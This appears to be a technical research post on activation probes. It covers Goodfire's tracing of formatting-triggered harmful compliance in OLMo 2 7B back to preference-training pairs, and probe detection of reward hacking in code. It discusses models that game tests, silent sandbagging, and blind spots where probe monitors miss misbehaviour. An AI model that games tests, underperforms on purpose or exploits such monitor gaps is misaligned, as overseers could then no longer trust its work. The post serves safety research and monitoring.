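Running both models' answers through a single model removes this difference in weights. The interpretability company Goodfire did this in *Probe-Based Data Attribution* to investigate an unwanted behaviour in OLMo 2 7B, whose developers released its checkpoints and training data. The behaviour involved harmful requests that included a formatting instruction, such as a request to spread false information about a competitor in no more than 50 words. The earlier checkpoint refused this request every time. The later checkpoint complied in 95% of its answers, but refused every time when the word limit was removed.

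Between the two checkpoints came preference training on 378,000 pairs of answers, in which the model learns to favour the accepted answer in each pair over the rejected one. To find the pairs responsible, Goodfire had Grok 4 write 8,000 harmful requests and kept the 150 on which only the later checkpoint complied, and only with a formatting instruction. The earlier checkpoint then read both models' answers, and the probe was the average difference in its activations:

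θ = (1/150) Σ [a(later checkpoint's answer) − a(earlier checkpoint's answer)]

Goodfire also ran every training pair through the same checkpoint. It subtracted the activations for the rejected answer from those for the accepted one and ranked the pairs by how closely this difference aligned with θ. In the top-ranked pairs, the accepted answer complied with a harmful or explicit request that the rejected answer refused.

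Goodfire removed the top 30,000 pairs, repeated the preference training, and measured how often the model gave harmful answers to 120 requests from real users. The rate of harmful answers fell by 63%. Swapping the accepted and rejected answers in those pairs instead cut the rate by 78%, but slightly reduced performance in mathematics. Twenty language models had written the answers in the training data, and removing every pair that involved any of the four worst models cut the rate by 84%.

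Two other ways of ranking the pairs worked less well than the probe when Goodfire removed 30,000 pairs, but better when it removed the smallest number it tested. One used GPT-5-mini to score how toxic each answer was. The other estimated each pair's influence from gradients, the adjustments that training on the pair would make to the weights. Ranking the data cost about $30 with the probe, $320 with gradients and $500 with GPT-5-mini. The $30 excludes the cost of building the probe, which involved generating 3.2 million answers and scoring them all with GPT-5-mini. Goodfire collected 100 answers per request from each checkpoint, with and without the formatting instruction.

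Retraining is a stronger test of the probe than its AUROC on the two checkpoints' answers. A probe that had learned only the later checkpoint's style would have picked out pairs that teach that style, and removing them probably wouldn't have reduced harmful answers. The test shows that the probe can find training data, but it doesn't show that the probe can monitor a model. θ may mostly represent compliance as opposed to refusal, which would be enough to find the pairs but not to distinguish harmful compliance from ordinary help.

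### One reader for both models

The same approach would work for reward hacking. The developer collects hacks from the final model and honest answers from a reference model, then runs them all through one frozen model. Using an earlier checkpoint as the reference requires no extra training, but the checkpoint differs from the final model in everything that training changed, including skill at the task. A model trained without the flaw should differ less because it was trained on the same problems. For the small model in Wong and colleagues' study, this extra training takes 8 to 12 hours on one high-end processor.

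Using a frozen reader does not remove the difference in writing style between the two models. Wong and colleagues found that 90% of hacks began with a code block, compared with 50% of answers from the model trained without the flaw. A detector that checked only whether an answer began with a code block would have an AUROC of ½(1 + 0.90 − 0.50) = 0.70.

The developer can estimate the style difference on prompts that don't offer the flaw. With h for the hacked model's average activation and r for the reference model's, the corrected probe is

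θ = [h(flaw) − r(flaw)] − [h(no flaw) − r(no flaw)]

This resembles the case-time-control design in medicine. A constant difference between the models appears in both brackets and cancels, as does any reaction they share to the sentence about `run_tests()`. When each model reads its own answers, the trace of fine-tuning also cancels, provided that it is equally strong on both kinds of prompt. The trace may be uneven because the hacked model trained only on prompts with the flaw. The hacked model may also keep overriding tests out of habit when the prompt doesn't mention them, and the developer has to exclude those answers. Using four averages instead of two makes the random error about 1.4 times as large.

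A frozen reader's activations depend only on the text, so a probe on them can't detect anything about the hacked model's state that the text doesn't reveal. This seems to matter little for detecting cheating in code. When Jiang and colleagues had Qwen3-8B reread the finished files, probes reached an AUROC of 0.998, compared with 0.974 to 0.987 for probes on its activations while writing them. Rereading took about 32 milliseconds instead of 3. But a frozen reader would probably detect nothing in models that misbehave without any sign in the text, such as those trained to underperform silently.

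Using the hacked model as the reader would allow the developer to apply the probe directly to its activations as it writes. The drawback is the same as when a lying model rereads honest answers without the honesty instruction: the probe could learn to detect unfamiliar text. The options compare as follows:

| Source of hacks and honest answers | Reader | Other differences between the classes |
|---|---|---|
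| Hacked model and reference model | Each reads its own | weights, style |
| Hacked model and reference model | Frozen earlier checkpoint | style |
| Hacked model and reference model | Hacked model | style, familiarity of the text |
| One checkpoint that produces both | That checkpoint | possibly the difficulty of the problem |

The last option avoids most of these problems, and Jiang and colleagues used a version of it. They criticise Wilhelm and colleagues for using labels that identify the model, and took both classes from Qwen3-8B before reinforcement learning, when about a fifth of its attempts involved a shortcut. They also calculated AUROC within each problem, so a detector couldn't score higher by recognising problems where cheating is more likely. In one later run, cheating had returned to 46% of passing solutions after 240 training steps. A probe trained on the earlier attempts,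 which had played no part in that run, flagged 96% of the shortcuts. This suggests that a contrast from an earlier checkpoint can remain useful after considerable further training, although the figure doesn't show how many honest solutions the probe would have flagged.

An earlier checkpoint can supply both classes only if it sometimes shows the behaviour. The shortcuts were common in this data partly because the prompts encouraged them. Where the tests were read-only, a first version of the prompt that didn't name the shortcut produced no cheating in 160 attempts. OLMo's earlier checkpoint refused all 150 requests used for Goodfire's probe, so the examples of compliance had to come from the later checkpoint.

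The two checks for probes trained on steered runs also work for a probe built from two models. For the first, the developer trains a second probe on two models that don't hack, such as two runs without the flaw, instead of steering with a random vector. For the second, the developer scores both original models' answers to ordinary questions, where neither has anything to hack, instead of scoring chats with and without steering. Neither check measures how well the probe separates the final model's hacks from its own honest solutions. Measuring that still requires some of the few honest solutions the final model produces.
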